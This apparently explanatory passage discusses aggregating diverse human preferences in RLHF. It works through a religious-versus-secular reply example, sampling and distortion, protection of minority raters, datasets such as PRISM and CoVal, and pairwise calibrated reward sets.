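| Only religious users | Always secular | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Only religious users | Sampling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Only secular users | Always secular | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Only secular users | Sampling | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

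Sampling lowers the average only when the majority is nearly indifferent. It raises the average by a fifth if everyone cares, and more than doubles it if only the majority cares. First choices are the same in all three cases, so a developer who collects only those can't tell which case applies. The developer might be able to tell from scores like PRISM's, if they are comparable enough between people.

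Sampling improves the worst case only slightly here. Always giving the secular reply has a distortion of 2.33, sampling in proportion to first choices has 2.2, and the best lottery has 1.92. Sampling helps much more when support is split evenly among four responses, which is the worst case for first choices.

A low average also doesn't show what individual users receive. When everyone cares which kind of reply they get, a secular user gets an unwelcome religious reply 40% of the time, and a religious user gets an unwelcome secular one 60% of the time. Someone who writes once about a death gets only one of these random replies. Groupwise learning could avoid leaving this to chance for both groups if the developer knows which group a user belongs to.

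### Average cost and the protection of minorities

When everyone cares, sampling does help the worse-off group, whose cost falls from 1 to 0.6. A fair coin lowers it further, to 0.5, but raises the average to 0.5. If the secular reply has probability p, the average cost is 0.6 − 0.2p, and the worse-off group's cost is the larger of p and 1 − p. Distortion measures only the average, so the developer has to decide separately how much higher an average cost to accept in order to lower the minority's cost.

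Kirk and colleagues found a similar conflict in PRISM. They let randomly drawn groups of participants choose one model for everybody, by average rating, then checked how other participants had rated it. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the American sample tended to be higher than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite on a slate.

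One way to make this trade-off is to maximise total utility while capping the harm to any person or group, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. Their method includes, as a special case, making the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the same setting, a single trained model can give everyone the same expected welfare as Random Dictatorship, or come arbitrarily close, so a developer who wants that rule's guarantees doesn't need a separate model for each rater.

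These methods need more information about each rater than one comparison gives. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but anyone concerned about the worse-off half would choose the first. One comparison per rater isn't enough to make that choice, because an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. They report that, under certain conditions on preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of voter. Choosing the best of three responses also reveals much more than choosing between two.

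To use such methods, a developer has to record which answers came from the same person. Community Alignment and PRISM both do this, with medians of 67 and 19 comparisons per rater. PRISM also links each rater's comparisons to a profile of that person.

Linked answers also help distinguish minority views from unreliable ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check whether raters have stable preferences before treating disagreement as a difference in values. Its experiments use PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Asking some raters the same question twice would take little extra effort and show how much of the split on a slate is likely to last.

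Summaries of feedback can also lose minority views. CoVal comes in a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted Islamic context, but the core version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. Yet it ordered 76% of pairs of new responses the same way as the crowd's average ranking, compared with 75% for the full version. Testing a summary against the average ranking may therefore fail to show that it has dropped minority views.

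### Keeping several reward models

A developer can keep several rewards and train a policy on each, instead of fitting one reward for everybody. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, choose the rewards and their weights so that, on every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards favouring one response matches the share of raters who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration. In the 60–40 example, two rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the raters exactly. A single reward has to put one response first, as if 100% of raters preferred it, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

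The method doesn't require records of who gave which answer or which groups people belong to. It does require the share of raters who prefer each response, so several people should judge the same pair. The number of rewards needed to bring the average squared error down to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters. But the data don't determine the rewards uniquely, so a reward in the set need not represent any real group. Perfect calibration can be computationally infeasible even for a single prompt with many responses, so the method adds rewards one at a time, each trained to reduce the remaining error. In the paper's experiments, the resulting sets had a lower error than the best possible single reward.

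The developer then has three ways to use the policies:

- The chatbot can show answers from several policies, or combine them into one. This suits requests for advice better than a message that needs one sympathetic reply.
- Users can pick the policy that suits them. When everyone cares, this brings both groups' costs to 0, provided that the set includes a policy for each group.
- The chatbot can draw a policy at random according to the weights. With the two rewards in the example, this is Random Dictatorship again, and some users still get replies they dislike.

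A calibrated set may include views that most raters would find unacceptable, so the researchers also show how to remove outliers. They measure how often each reward disagrees with a random rater on a random pair, and remove those that disagree far more often than the best possible reward. The religious reward in the example would be kept, because its 60% disagreement rate is not far above the secular reward's 40%. But suppose 95% of raters agree with each other on every pair and the other 5% always disagree with them. The minority's reward then disagrees 95% of the time and the majority's 5%, so the minority's looks like an extreme outlier. Removing it adds only 0.0025 to the squared error, but leaves those users without a policy.

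Disagreement scores don't distinguish dangerous views from harmless but unusual ones, so a developer who prunes this way has to decide separately which views to exclude. OpenAI expects that no single default will satisfy everyone and says future work could define several, each reflecting a different value system. So far, its study has changed only one set of defaults, and the researchers focused on preferences that participants shared.
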